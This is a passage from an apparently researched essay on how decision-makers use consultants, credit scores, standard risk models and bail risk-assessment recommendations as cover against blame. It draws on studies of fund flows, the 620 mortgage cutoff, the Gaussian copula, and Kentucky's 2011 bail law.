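*Institutional Investor Expectations, Manager Performance, and Fund Flows* (Jones and Martinez, 2017) provides a more direct test. It uses surveys in which sponsors rated the managers they employed, including how well they expected each to perform. If sponsors follow consultants because they believe them, a recommendation should raise the sponsor's own forecast, and the money should follow the forecast. In a statistical model that includes all the factors, only the forecast should then matter. Instead, money followed past returns and consultants' recommendations far more than their effect on forecasts could explain, while the forecasts themselves had at most a marginal influence. Jones and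 Martinez conclude that sponsors act on whatever is easiest to defend to superiors, stakeholders and possibly the courts. Sponsors also know that if a widely recommended manager fails, they will not be the only ones who chose that manager, much like Maya when she copies Ruth.

This is the best evidence in the consulting literature that people set aside their own judgment for protection, but it falls short of proof. The survey firm combined the answers into one score per manager, so the study compares average forecasts with overall flows of money, and we can't tell whether any individual sponsor acted against its own forecast. Chief investment officers most often filled in the survey, but a plan's trustees may have the last word, and trustees who trust the consultant more than their own staff are not being defensive. Jones and Martinez also found that sponsors' forecasts did not reliably predict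 performance either, so the sponsors probably lost little accuracy by ignoring their own forecasts.

There is also good evidence that sponsors simply didn't know how well consultants' picks performed. In *Virtual Reality*, Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) compared what three leading consultants had told clients with the firms' records from 2006 to 2015, which the UK's financial regulator had obtained. The consultants claimed that their recommended funds beat their benchmarks by between 1.64% and 2.51% a year, but these funds earned 0.20% a year less than similar funds that clients could have chosen. Part of the difference arose because the average institutional fund also beat its benchmark before fees, so a consultant picking at random would have seemed skilled. Some consultants also counted simulated returns, or dropped funds that had not stayed on their lists long enough. One claimed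 that 88% of its recommended funds beat their benchmarks over five years, whereas Cookson and colleagues found that about 52% of the three firms' picks beat the median fund of their type. A sponsor who believed the consultants' figures would have followed their advice because it seemed accurate.

Even a sponsor who doubted the figures had reasons to keep paying. Cookson and colleagues estimate that a plan with $1 billion pays about 0.02% a year, or $200,000, which covers other advice as well. Recommended funds also strayed less from their benchmarks, which did not improve returns but would have given trustees fewer large shortfalls to explain. British law requires pension trustees to obtain and consider written advice from someone they reasonably believe to be qualified. This is a form of process accountability, since trustees can comply even if the advice turns out to be worthless. The rule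 cannot explain the demand in the American data, but it shows how a legal duty can sustain demand for advice regardless of its quality.

### Borrowed legitimacy

Consultants can lend authority to a decision only if the people who question it respect consultants. Earlier research showed that clients often hire consultants to legitimize decisions. *Consulting in Context* (Seidenschnur, Galwa and colleagues, 2022) examines how consultants gain their own legitimacy, using interviews conducted between 2015 and 2017 with 41 consultants and 38 clients in German public administration and universities. In public administration, consultants had to adapt to bureaucratic procedure and hierarchy. In universities, they had to satisfy administrators and take account of academic traditions, and professors could block projects they disliked. In both settings, clients who worked closely with the consultants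 helped build their standing. The two fields also differed in how people viewed failed projects and the consequences for clients.

The interviews suggest that whether consultants provide cover depends on local opinion of them, and that a person who wants cover may have to make an effort to get it. A university president who cites a consulting firm to professors who think little of consultants may gain nothing. The researchers found their interviewees by referral, and the interviews do not show how often officials hired consultants for cover or whether the decisions were good.

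An AI system sold as a defensible adviser would face the same problem. Like investment consultants, it might find buyers without giving good advice, because the fee is modest and clients cannot check its record. Still, the Belgian evidence is a reason not to assume that the advice would be bad, because the same consulting engagement can protect a manager and make the company more productive. Unlike an AI system, a consulting firm can answer for its mistakes. It can lose the client or be sued, or it can refund part of its fee, as Deloitte did over a faulty report for the Australian government that it had prepared partly with AI.

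## Credit scores and standard risk models

An official who follows a numerical rule can defend a decision by pointing to a calculation that anyone else would have done the same way, much as a client who hires consultants can point to experts who backed the decision. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that this explains much of the spread of numbers in public life. He thought the pressure to use them often came from politics, whereas the usual view is that other fields copied the methods of the natural sciences because those methods worked. Officials turn to fixed rules of calculation when outsiders suspect them of acting arbitrarily, and unelected officials need such rules most.

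Professionals often disliked giving up their discretion. Surfing Complexity (2024), a blog review of Porter's book, retells his account of how the American accountants' institute wrote standards for its members so that nobody else would impose rules on them. Walter Wilcox, an accountant, complained in 1941 that costs "give a false impression of accuracy". The standards gave the profession something to show its critics, whether or not the accounts became more truthful.

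### The Army engineers

Porter's main American example is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams, levees and harbors. His chapter on the Corps, *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, begins early in the twentieth century, when people usually accepted the Corps' figures on its authority alone and it had little need for standard methods. In 1927 Congress told the Corps to study the prospects for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control in every major river basin. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps then used rough comparisons of benefits and costs to keep its growing programs in check. The Flood Control Act of 1936 formally required the comparison, allowing the federal government to take part in a project only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue",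 exceeded the estimated costs. Porter called the act an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits".

Around 1940, railroads and utility companies, which stood to lose business to public waterways and dams, disputed the figures, and rival federal agencies counted benefits differently. When the agencies failed to agree on a common method, they looked to economics for principles that would settle the matter. Porter (2007), in *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*, stresses that practicing engineers developed the technique before economists got involved. *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, by the British campaign group The Corner House, adds that elected politicians and other agencies could challenge American engineers more easily than their counterparts in France or Britain, so the Americans needed to have an explanation ready.

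The calculations did influence which projects went ahead. *The Political Economy of Pork*, a study of proposed Corps projects, found that legislators' pursuit of local spending wasted significant sums, but that efficiency and fairness also played prominent roles. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined eight more recent flood studies and found that the Corps had typically recommended the plan with the greatest net benefit. The calculations were less effective at settling disputes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a long dispute over flood control in a Washington State river basin that cost-benefit analysis failed to resolve and even added to.

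Fear of criticism also limited what the engineers analyzed. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Gilbert F. White*, the geographer recalled that engineers agreed it was worth studying ways to reduce flood damage without building structures. But he said the work was beyond their training, and they did not want to publish analyses that outside specialists would criticize. If White is right, the Corps neglected some possibly good options because its staff could not defend the numbers.

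### How 620 became a line

American mortgage lending went through a similar change in the 1990s. Until then a loan officer read each file, asked about irregular income or missed payments, and sometimes interviewed the applicant to judge character. Lenders replaced much of this with the FICO score, a single number designed by the company Fair Isaac. It ranks people by their chance of missing a payment or having worse credit trouble in the next two years. It draws on their borrowing history and leaves out income and assets. Nearly all scores fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a lower risk.

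Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, did the most to spread use of the score. Their research showed that borrowers who scored 620 or less were a very small share of the total but accounted for about half of eventual defaults. In 1995 Freddie Mac wrote to its lenders and set three levels of scrutiny. Borrowers above 660 needed only a basic review, and those between 620 and 660 needed a comprehensive review. For borrowers below 620, lenders were to examine the whole credit history in particular detail. They were also to treat the score as a strong sign that the borrower was not willing enough to repay, "unless there are extenuating circumstances".

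Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2011, published in a journal in 2014) traced how the rule then spread. Fannie Mae soon adopted the same cutoffs. By one account it had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had rejected. Contracts bound lenders to follow the guidelines, and a lender that ignored them could face a lawsuit or lose its biggest customers. Both companies also supplied software that took in the credit score, the size of the loan relative to the house's value, and the borrower's debts relative to income. A recommendation to approve usually settled the decision, while a "refer" sent the file to a person. The software calculated risk smoothly, but its designers added rules at the cutoffs for turning that prediction into a recommendation, so an applicant with a score of 620 was noticeably more likely to get an approval than a nearly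 identical applicant with 619.

Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac made a score of 620 a minimum, and both said so repeatedly. But a loan officer could approve a borrower above 620 with little work, and had to find reasons to offset a lower score. The economists Keys and colleagues found that nearly all of the several large subprime lenders they checked, which served riskier borrowers, used 620 in their lending criteria. Among mortgages too large for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, Bubb and Kaufman counted, between 2003 and 2007, 1,530 loans to borrowers with a score of 619 and 3,238 to those with a score of 620.

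### Two explanations for the jump in defaults

Loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 defaulted more often than loans to borrowers just below it, when they should have defaulted slightly less often. Economists disagreed about why, and the disagreement mattered because many people blamed the 2008 financial crisis on lenders who no longer cared whether borrowers could repay. By then, most lenders sold their mortgages to firms that bundled them into securities, a process called securitization. Investors could see the credit score and the terms of the loan, but not what a loan officer might learn by asking questions.

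Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, argued that investors preferred loans to borrowers with credit scores above 620, so lenders expected to sell those loans and screened them less carefully. The study covered more than a million subprime home loans that lenders made between 2001 and 2006 and then sold. Among loans with little or no proof of the borrower's income, there were about twice as many just above 620 as just below it. The two groups had similar interest rates and down payments, but the loans just above 620 were 10% to 25% more likely to default within two years, a difference of 0.5 to 1 percentage point on an average default rate of about 5%.

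Two further findings supported this reading. The number of loans with full paperwork showed a similar jump at a score of 600, but defaults did not, as expected if a loan officer's own inquiries mattered mainly when documents were thin. Keys and colleagues also studied Georgia and New Jersey, which passed strict laws against predatory lending in 2002. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate securities containing loans from these states, which made the loans harder to sell. The jumps at the cutoff shrank while the laws were in force and returned after the states relaxed them.

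Bubb and Kaufman pointed out that this study looked only at loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show that a loan above 620 was more likely to be sold. Their own data included loans that lenders kept. Among loans small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the share of borrowers who fell at least 61 days behind within three years jumped at 620 by 3.3 percentage points, from 23.2%, while the share of loans sold fell by 0.6 points. Among larger loans, defaults jumped by 3.4 points and the share sold rose by only 2 points, from about 81%. The cutoffs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down. The laws in Georgia and New Jersey restricted risky lending directly, so they could have changed the pattern of defaults even if selling loans had no effect on it.

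Bubb and Kaufman think the cutoff arises because a careful review has a fixed cost. Suppose a review costs $1,000 on a $200,000 loan and catches a quarter of the people who would default, and that the lender loses the whole loan in a default. The review then pays for itself only if the applicant's chance of default is above 2%, so a sensible lender reviews only applicants whose scores imply a higher risk than that. Just above the cutoff score, 2% of loans default, compared with about 1.5% just below it, where the review has removed a quarter of the defaulters. This jump appears even if the lender keeps every loan.

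This model probably leaves something out, because its review turns away only people who would have defaulted. Among the larger mortgages, the number of loans halved just below 620. For the review alone to cause that drop, more than half of the borrowers just above 620 would have had to be future defaulters. Among the smaller mortgages, for which Bubb and Kaufman report the rates, only about a quarter were. Lenders therefore seem to have lost many borrowers below 620 who would have repaid. Some of them may have given up or borrowed elsewhere, and some loan officers may have found it easier to refuse than to justify an exception.

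Keys and his co-authors later replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two separate markets, and that only private buyers of low-documentation loans used the 620 rule. Bubb and Kaufman contest this in a companion paper (2011), and show in their main paper that at least 18% of the smaller loans had belonged at different times to private buyers and to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) used data on both sold and bank-held loans and concluded that securitization had affected lenders' decisions in the subprime market for low-documentation loans, partly through how quickly lenders could sell the loans.

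On both accounts, the credit score determined how closely a lender examined an application. Saving effort and satisfying the buyer were reason enough, so neither account depends on lenders fearing blame. But the contracts did give lenders some protection. Buyers often audited loans and could make a lender take back any that broke the agreed standards, so a lender that had followed the standards was less likely to bear the loss.

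### How good the scores were

Scores also spread because they worked, giving lenders a cheap way to identify a small group responsible for half of all defaults. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had seen far more mortgages than any single lender, so a loan officer who used their software drew on much more experience than her own. Gates, Perry and Zorn reported in *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (2002) that Freddie Mac's software predicted default more accurately than human underwriters and approved more applicants. They worked at Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result, but the finding is plausible. Automatically approving the easy cases also let underwriters spend their time on the doubtful ones.

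The strongest evidence that the software was useful is that lenders also ran it on loans they meant to keep rather than sell. They would bear the losses on those loans, so they had no reason to choose a tool only because a buyer liked it. The case for a cutoff at exactly 620 is weaker. Bubb and Kaufman accept that an ideal rule would vary with the rest of the application, and they call the actual rule imperfect but useful. A single number for the whole industry was much easier to write into contracts and software.

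Another limit is that the scores predict trouble over two years, while mortgages typically run for decades. Keys and colleagues cite a study by Freddie Mac researchers in which the scores' predictive power was about a quarter lower over three to five years.

A more serious problem is that a model can lose accuracy because people act on it. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants with the same score would default. Loan officers interview all 100 and turn away 10 of those 20, so 10 of the 90 loans go bad, or 11%. A model fitted to these loans will predict an 11% default rate for that score. If lenders then rely on the score and stop interviewing, all 100 applicants get loans and 20% default. The score describes the applicants as well as it did before, but the model now misses almost half of the defaults. Economists call this a Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that patterns in past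 data can break down when people change their behavior.

Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, found this pattern in subprime mortgages. In 1997, credit scores and loan size relative to house value explained only 3% of the variation in interest rates. By 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped considering much else. The researchers fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000 and found that it predicted too few defaults among later loans. Its errors were worst for borrowers with low scores, small down payments or little paperwork, the people a loan officer would have learned most about by making inquiries. As a check, they fitted a model to the earliest loans and used it to predict defaults on loans from 1999 and 2000, when lenders still sold relatively few mortgages, and its errors averaged about zero.

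Falling house prices explain part of the failure, but about half of the error remained when Rajan and colleagues allowed for them and kept refitting the model to newer loans. Lenders' neglect of other information is a good explanation for the rest, though lending standards also changed in other ways. Either way, the good record that made the model easy to defend came from a period when people were still checking borrowers themselves.

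### A risk model that its users distrusted

Banks also pooled corporate loans and bonds into collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs, and sold claims on them in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only if much of the pool defaults. To price the tranches, a bank has to estimate how likely borrowers are to default together, and the standard tool for this was a family of models called the Gaussian copula.

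MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'The Formula That Killed Wall Street'*, trace its use in finance to the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, who worked out a simple version between 1987 and 1991. It assumes a very large pool of equal loans, each with the same probability of default p. The values of any two borrowers' assets have the same correlation ρ, because all of them depend partly on the economy. If the economy turns out z standard deviations worse than average, then

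share of loans that default = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + z√ρ) / √(1 − ρ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table applies the formula to MacKenzie and Spears's example of loans with a 2% chance of default.

| Correlation | Chance that more than 10% of the loans default | Share that default in the worst 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Practically nil | At least 3.4% |
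| 0.30 | 3.7% | At least 18% |
| 0.99 | 2.6% | More than 99% |

In every row, 2% of the loans default on average. But a tranche that loses money only after 10% of the loans have failed is almost perfectly safe in the first row and clearly risky in the second. The tranche's price depends heavily on the correlation, which is very hard to measure. David Li, an actuary by training, later extended the approach to predict when borrowers would default, borrowing a technique that insurance researchers had used to model how one spouse's death raises the other's risk of dying.

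In a companion article, *'A device for being able to book P&L'* (profit and loss), MacKenzie and Spears (2014) asked why the modelers at banks, known as quants, used these models. They drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with quants. Of the eight quants interviewed before the crisis began in 2007, five commented on the model's quality. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it, and the fifth admitted that it underestimated extreme events. A common complaint was that the correlation should be a property of the pool, but traders always had to enter a higher correlation for the top tranche than for the middle ones to match market prices. One quant agreed with people who called the approach an "elaborate interpolation" and not a model at all.

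For some years there was no good alternative to the standard model. Better models appeared in the second half of the 2000s, yet MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank, a fairly small participant in the market, that had switched. Traders' bonuses explain much of this. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year product worth 95 for 100. She wants the bank to count the profit of 5 immediately, since she will probably have left before the ten years are up. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors and regulators wanted better evidence for such profits. They accepted a correlation calculated from market prices with the standard model, and they were more likely to question an unusual model. Risk controllers also used the standard model to judge whether a trader had protected her position against price changes. A quant who insisted on a different model could therefore have cost the traders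 their bonuses, and one interviewee expected that the traders would then leave for competitors.

Here the reward for defensibility was money more than protection from blame. In the earlier model of the manager, this reward raises the credit for a success with the aid above the credit for a success without it.

The quants also had a reason based on accuracy for using the standard model. Nearly everyone priced CDOs with it, so it predicted the next day's prices well, even if it predicted defaults poorly. One quant imagined inventing a far better model and explained that it could lose money for years, because other traders would keep setting prices with the old one. He would be proved right only long after he had left the bank. For traders, whose results depend on prices, the standard model may have been the more accurate choice.

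The interviews have weaknesses, since few took place before the 2008 crisis and experts may like to present themselves as skeptics. Still, the critical remarks in the interviews before it cannot be hindsight.

*Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon 2009), a popular magazine article, blamed Li's formula for the crisis. MacKenzie and Spears disagree, because the quants' departments lost a great deal but not enough to destroy a large bank. The fatal losses came from CDOs built out of mortgage securities, which rating agencies had assessed with related models. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same type of mortgage, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies also estimated mortgage defaults using data from years when house prices were rising. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these products and Merrill Lynch $26 billion.

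Many investment managers could buy only highly rated securities, or only small amounts of anything else, so a high rating gave them permission to buy as well as information about risk. MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) which correlation model the firm used, and got a blank stare because it had none of its own. Sellers exploited this reliance on ratings. Two interviewees had used software to find the highest-yielding, and therefore probably riskiest, pools that would still earn top ratings. Their searches favored securities whose risk the agencies had underestimated. This is another way a model can lose accuracy once people act on it.

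### How a number becomes safe to rely on

In these cases a number became safe to rely on in three steps: an outside authority endorsed it, peers used it, and anyone who departed from it had to explain why.

An endorsement carries weight when the authority behind it can reward or punish. Congress could refuse to fund a dam, and Freddie Mac could stop buying a lender's mortgages. Endorsements can also spread beyond the cases that the authority studied. Freddie Mac worked with Standard & Poor's to validate its software for loans that Freddie Mac would not buy, and lenders came to use the software for those loans too. Lenders also tended to adopt a simpler rule than the one endorsed, treating a credit score of 620 as the line between good and bad borrowers although Fannie Mae had said there was no minimum score.

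A model can be in wide use before auditors endorse it. Auditors accepted the Gaussian copula partly because it was already the market standard. J.P. Morgan, whose quants developed the version that became standard, took about a year to adopt it for its own valuations, and did so because everyone else had. A manager who fails along with her peers also suffers less damage to her reputation, as in the herding models, but the banks had a more practical reason to use the same model, since they needed to know what others would pay.

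Having to explain departures from a credit score or standard model constrains even people who distrust it. Advantage Mortgage, a subprime lender, required a second review of every loan with a credit score below 620, however strong the rest of the application. A service called Totem sent banks' trading desks made-up CDOs to price each month and showed them how their prices compared with those of other banks. Quants whose prices were close to the average satisfied their bank's finance department and were not asked to justify them, even if the average was wrong. The easiest way to get close to the average was to use the standard model with standard inputs.

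A standard model can therefore stay in use after a public failure. On some days in 2005, and more often during the crisis, no correlation figure could make the Gaussian copula match market prices. Quants had assumed that creditors always recover 40% of what a bankrupt company owes them. They changed the model so that recoveries fell in a bad economy, and banks kept using it because traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood it. The rating agencies also corrected their models, but late. In November 2007, months after the crisis had begun, Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on mortgages without proof of income or assets by about 60%.

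## Bail judges and algorithmic recommendations

Lenders and banks relied on standard numbers for convenience and bonuses as well as for protection from blame, which makes the effect of protection hard to isolate. A better test would keep a decision aid's predictions the same and change only how much protection it gives. Kentucky came close to this in June 2011, when a state law added a recommendation to a risk rating that bail judges could already get.

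### A recommendation added to an old prediction

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides on what terms the defendant can leave jail before trial. Judges often require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to get out. The legal aim is to set the lowest bail that will bring the defendant back to court and protect the public. Defendants who cannot pay stay in jail even though no court has convicted them. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges who could not pay bail of $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

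In Kentucky in 2011, a court employee known as a pretrial officer interviewed each new defendant and phoned a judge within 24 hours, and the judge decided on bail in a few minutes. The officer also filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, which the state had built by fitting a regression to its own past cases. The checklist predicted whether a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. A pending case added seven points, a past conviction for felony escape added three, and the lack of a verified local address added two. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Officers told judges the risk level but not the points.

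House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after a decade of growth in the number of people behind bars. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and in practice a couple of words on the phone, such as "flight risk", were enough. The law also required officers and judges to discuss the risk level, which had previously been optional.

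The economist Alex Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Her data cover about 131,000 first bail decisions between 18 March 2011 and 30 June 2013, a period in which the checklist and its scoring stayed the same. She left out offenses for which the same law told police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the law may have reduced arrests for these offenses and so changed the mix of bail cases.

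The new recommendation applied to the roughly 90% of cases that fell in the low or moderate bands. Before the law, judges had granted release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, in only 32% of cases. The checklist ranked defendants by risk, but the legislature decided how much risk was acceptable when it recommended leniency below 14 points. To match what judges were already doing, it would have had to set the cutoff at 4.

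### What each explanation predicts

Albright's model of a judge resembles the earlier model of a manager who receives less blame for errors made with an aid. A judge who releases someone without bail makes a visible mistake if that person then commits a crime. If she demands money and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out how he would have behaved. Albright assumes that judges care only about damage to their reputation, and that a judge escapes blame when a defendant pays bail and then offends, because her strictness looks justified.

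Let m be the chance of misconduct after lenient bail and C the cost to the judge if it happens. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail and D the cost she sees in that. She demands money when

mC > dD, or equivalently m > dD/C.

With invented values of 0.5 for d, 1 for D and 5 for C, the judge demands money bail whenever she thinks the chance of misconduct is above 10%.

Suppose that a recommendation only passes on the prediction behind it. The judge already knows that the defendant is at moderate risk, so the recommendation does not change her estimate of m, and her decisions should stay the same. Now suppose that the recommendation also lets her share the blame, and C falls from 5 to 3. Her threshold rises from 10% to about 17%, and she grants lenient bail to defendants in that range from whom she would have required money bail before. High-risk defendants get no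 recommendation, so her treatment of them should stay the same under both theories.

### Two comparisons

Albright first used a difference-in-differences design, comparing low- and moderate-risk defendants, who got a new recommendation, with high-risk defendants. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points in the first group relative to the second, from a base of 31%, an increase of about 50%. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13. It was 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% for defendants with a score of 0, and 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18% for those with a score of 13.

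Her second design looked only at defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. Defendants with 13 points differ little from those with 14, but after the law only those with 13 had a recommendation of leniency. Judges were then 12.7 percentage points more likely to grant them lenient bail. The gap had already been 6.5 percentage points before the law, because the two groups had different risk labels and those with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. The recommendation therefore seems to account for the other 6.2 percentage points. Defendants with 14 points received lenient bail 16% of the time, so this is a relative increase of about 40%.

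The requirement to discuss risk levels complicates both results, because some judges may have started hearing the levels only in June 2011. Albright estimated how often judges heard them before then by using the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The label made a difference of 9.9 points there after the law and 7.9 points before it. If judges respond to labels in the same way whenever they hear them, they must have heard them in about 80% of cases before the law. Adjusting for the 20% of cases in which they did not reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or roughly 30% to 40%.

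These figures describe defendants near the line, whereas the 50% covers everyone at low or moderate risk. They are also less certain than the narrow range suggests. Albright had less than three months of data from before the law, and the 80% comes from comparing two estimates whose difference was not statistically significant. If judges actually used the labels in only half of cases, the same arithmetic would put the bottom of the range at about zero. An earlier version, Albright (2024), gave 50% for cases near the line, so the estimate has since come down. According to Albright's December 2025 CV, a journal had asked her to revise and resubmit the paper.

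A separate, more persuasive check comes from the roughly 7% of cases that were misdemeanors in which the defendant had no risk points. Any judge could see that these defendants were low risk and would learn nothing new from the official label. Yet lenient bail rose for them as well, by about 15 percentage points from 66%. Better information about the defendants would not easily explain this increase.

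### Whether it was cover

The results count against the theory that the recommendation merely repeated the prediction. They do not show whether judges felt safer from blame, because Albright did not measure blame or judges' fear of it. She says only that her findings are "consistent with" recommendations reducing judges' liability. The March 2024 version used the phrase "reputational cover", while her abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website uses the more cautious "changing the cost of certain decisions".

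The recommendation may have informed judges in a way the model leaves out. A judge can infer from "moderate" that a defendant is riskier than some others, but not how often such people commit new crimes. A judge who had taken the word to mean serious danger might have learned from the law that officials with access to the figures considered these defendants safe enough to release. Her estimate of m would fall and she would become more lenient, without considering blame. This explanation works less well for the misdemeanor cases with no points, where judges presumably had little fear to begin with.

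Judges may also have gone along because they thought it their job to respect the legislature's stated policy. Or they may have found it easier. Saying "flight risk" takes only a second, but a judge deciding cases by phone in a few minutes each may still let the default stand when she has no strong view. The law may also have made money bail harder to defend without making lenient bail any safer. In the invented example, raising D from 1 to 1.67 moves the threshold to 17%, just as lowering C from 5 to 3 does, and bail records would look the same in either case.

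Albright offers some anecdotes to support the idea that recommendations give judges cover. Journalists reported that after a bail reform in New York, judges there often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man killed people after the district attorney's office had sought low bail for him. Critics called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the request did not fit the man's risk assessment. These cases show the kind of pressure Albright has in mind, but they involve a binding law and a prosecutor, so they provide little evidence about Kentucky.

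For the sociological study *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges handling pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in different regions. One judge admitted using the score "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted a defendant locked up, the judge would point to the statute and the score. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that might put them in it the next day. Many opened hearings by announcing that a validated risk assessment guided their decisions. When a score was inconvenient, they ruled "despite" it and gave their own reasons. Esthappan observed that judges faced political consequences for releasing someone against a score, but not for being harsher than a score recommended.

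Judges in the same interviews also gave other reasons for using the scores. One said the score was most useful when he had just run into court and had no time to read the file. Another thought the tool's recommendation would be more accurate than a judge's gut feeling when the judge was going to release the defendant anyway. The sample is small, partly chosen for convenience, and made up of judges willing to talk, so it cannot show how often self-protection was the main reason. It does show that some judges knowingly use scores as cover.

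The protection in Kentucky also came from the legislature, which had made the recommendation. McKay quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient choice "may go to the legislature". The same advice from a software company might not have been accepted as an excuse. The tool was a points checklist that a clerk could add up by hand, so Albright's result is more about official backing for a prediction than about the sophistication of the model. Freddie Mac's letter to lenders is the closest parallel in the earlier cases, since it also came from a body with power over the people it advised.

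*Risk Assessment as Policy* (Hausman, 2024) studies a similar change at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains people for deportation. According to Albright, release rates fell by half after the agency's software stopped recommending release, although the software's predictions changed at the same time. Hausman notes that the recommendations may have carried more weight because ICE officers, unlike independent judges, answer to supervisors. It is hard for a superior to blame a subordinate for following a recommendation that the superior wrote.

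### How long the effect lasted

Even with the legislature's backing, most judges did not delegate the decision. Adding Albright's 15 percentage points to the earlier 31% gives lenient bail in about 46% of the cases where the law recommended it, so judges still demanded money in more than half of them.

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases and found that bail practice changed markedly at first, but judges drifted back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by early 2016. The share of defendants who got out of jail changed less, presumably because some of those spared money bail would have paid it. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that the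 release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, and would have risen by 37 if judges had always followed the recommendation.

If the law had permanently reduced the blame for a failed release, judges should have stayed lenient, but they did not. Stevenson found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose with the releases, so judges may have seen some releases go wrong and learned that citing the law's recommendation satisfied fewer people than they had hoped. Esthappan reads her results as showing that judges used the tool less as officials stopped promoting it. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that risk scores also changed the sentences judges gave for felonies, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. A return to old habits, a fading sense of duty and weak protection from blame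 would all produce this pattern. Albright's data end in mid-2013 and cannot help distinguish between these explanations.

### When an error against the advice costs extra

Albright's judge gains from following a recommendation because it reduces the penalty for a mistake. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) instead adds a penalty for mistakes made after going against the advice. Its model has a designer, who writes the algorithm and wants the best decisions overall, and a decision-maker, such as a judge, who shares that goal but also wants to avoid the added penalty.

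Two errors are possible. Detaining someone who would have behaved costs c₁, and releasing someone who then offends costs c₂. Without an algorithm, the judge releases a defendant when her estimate of the risk is no higher than c₁/(c₁ + c₂). If she detains someone against a recommendation to release, and he would have behaved, she suffers an additional Δ₁. If she releases someone against a recommendation to detain, and he offends, she suffers an additional Δ₂. Her thresholds become

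(c₁ + Δ₁)/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₁) after advice to release, and c₁/(c₁ + c₂ + Δ₂) after advice to detain.

The table gives an example with c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4, Δ₁ = 1 and Δ₂ = 5, all invented.

| Algorithm's advice | Highest risk at which the judge releases |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Release | 33% |
| Detain | 10% |

The judge's risk estimate already reflects whatever she learned from the advice, so the shift in her threshold is a distortion on top of any sensible updating. Suppose the algorithm recommends detention, but in court the defendant explains his missed appearances convincingly, and the judge puts his risk at 15%. Releasing him has an expected loss to society of 0.60, and detaining him has an expected loss of 0.85. But a failed release would now mean a loss of 9 for the judge instead of 4, so release has an expected loss to her of 1.35, and she detains him despite what she learned by listening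 to him.

McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why an error is worse for someone who overrode a recommendation. One is institutional, such as an audit or a backlash after a failed override. The other is psychological. People tend to feel losses more sharply than equal gains, so if they treat the advice as their starting point, an error made by departing from it hurts more. A judge might therefore stick to a recommendation to spare herself regret, even if nobody would ever criticize her. This is another explanation of the Kentucky results that does not involve liability.

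Since the distortion comes from the advice, McLaughlin and Spiess propose giving less of it. If judges are afraid to override a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should sometimes recommend release where it would otherwise have recommended detention. Better still, it could return "don't know" in the cases where its prediction is least certain. This loses little information, because a recommendation in a borderline case is not much better than a guess. The judge then goes back to the 20% threshold and uses what she knows, including that the risk is neither clearly high nor clearly low. Where judges see only a score and read a recommendation into it, McLaughlin and Spiess propose withholding some scores as well.

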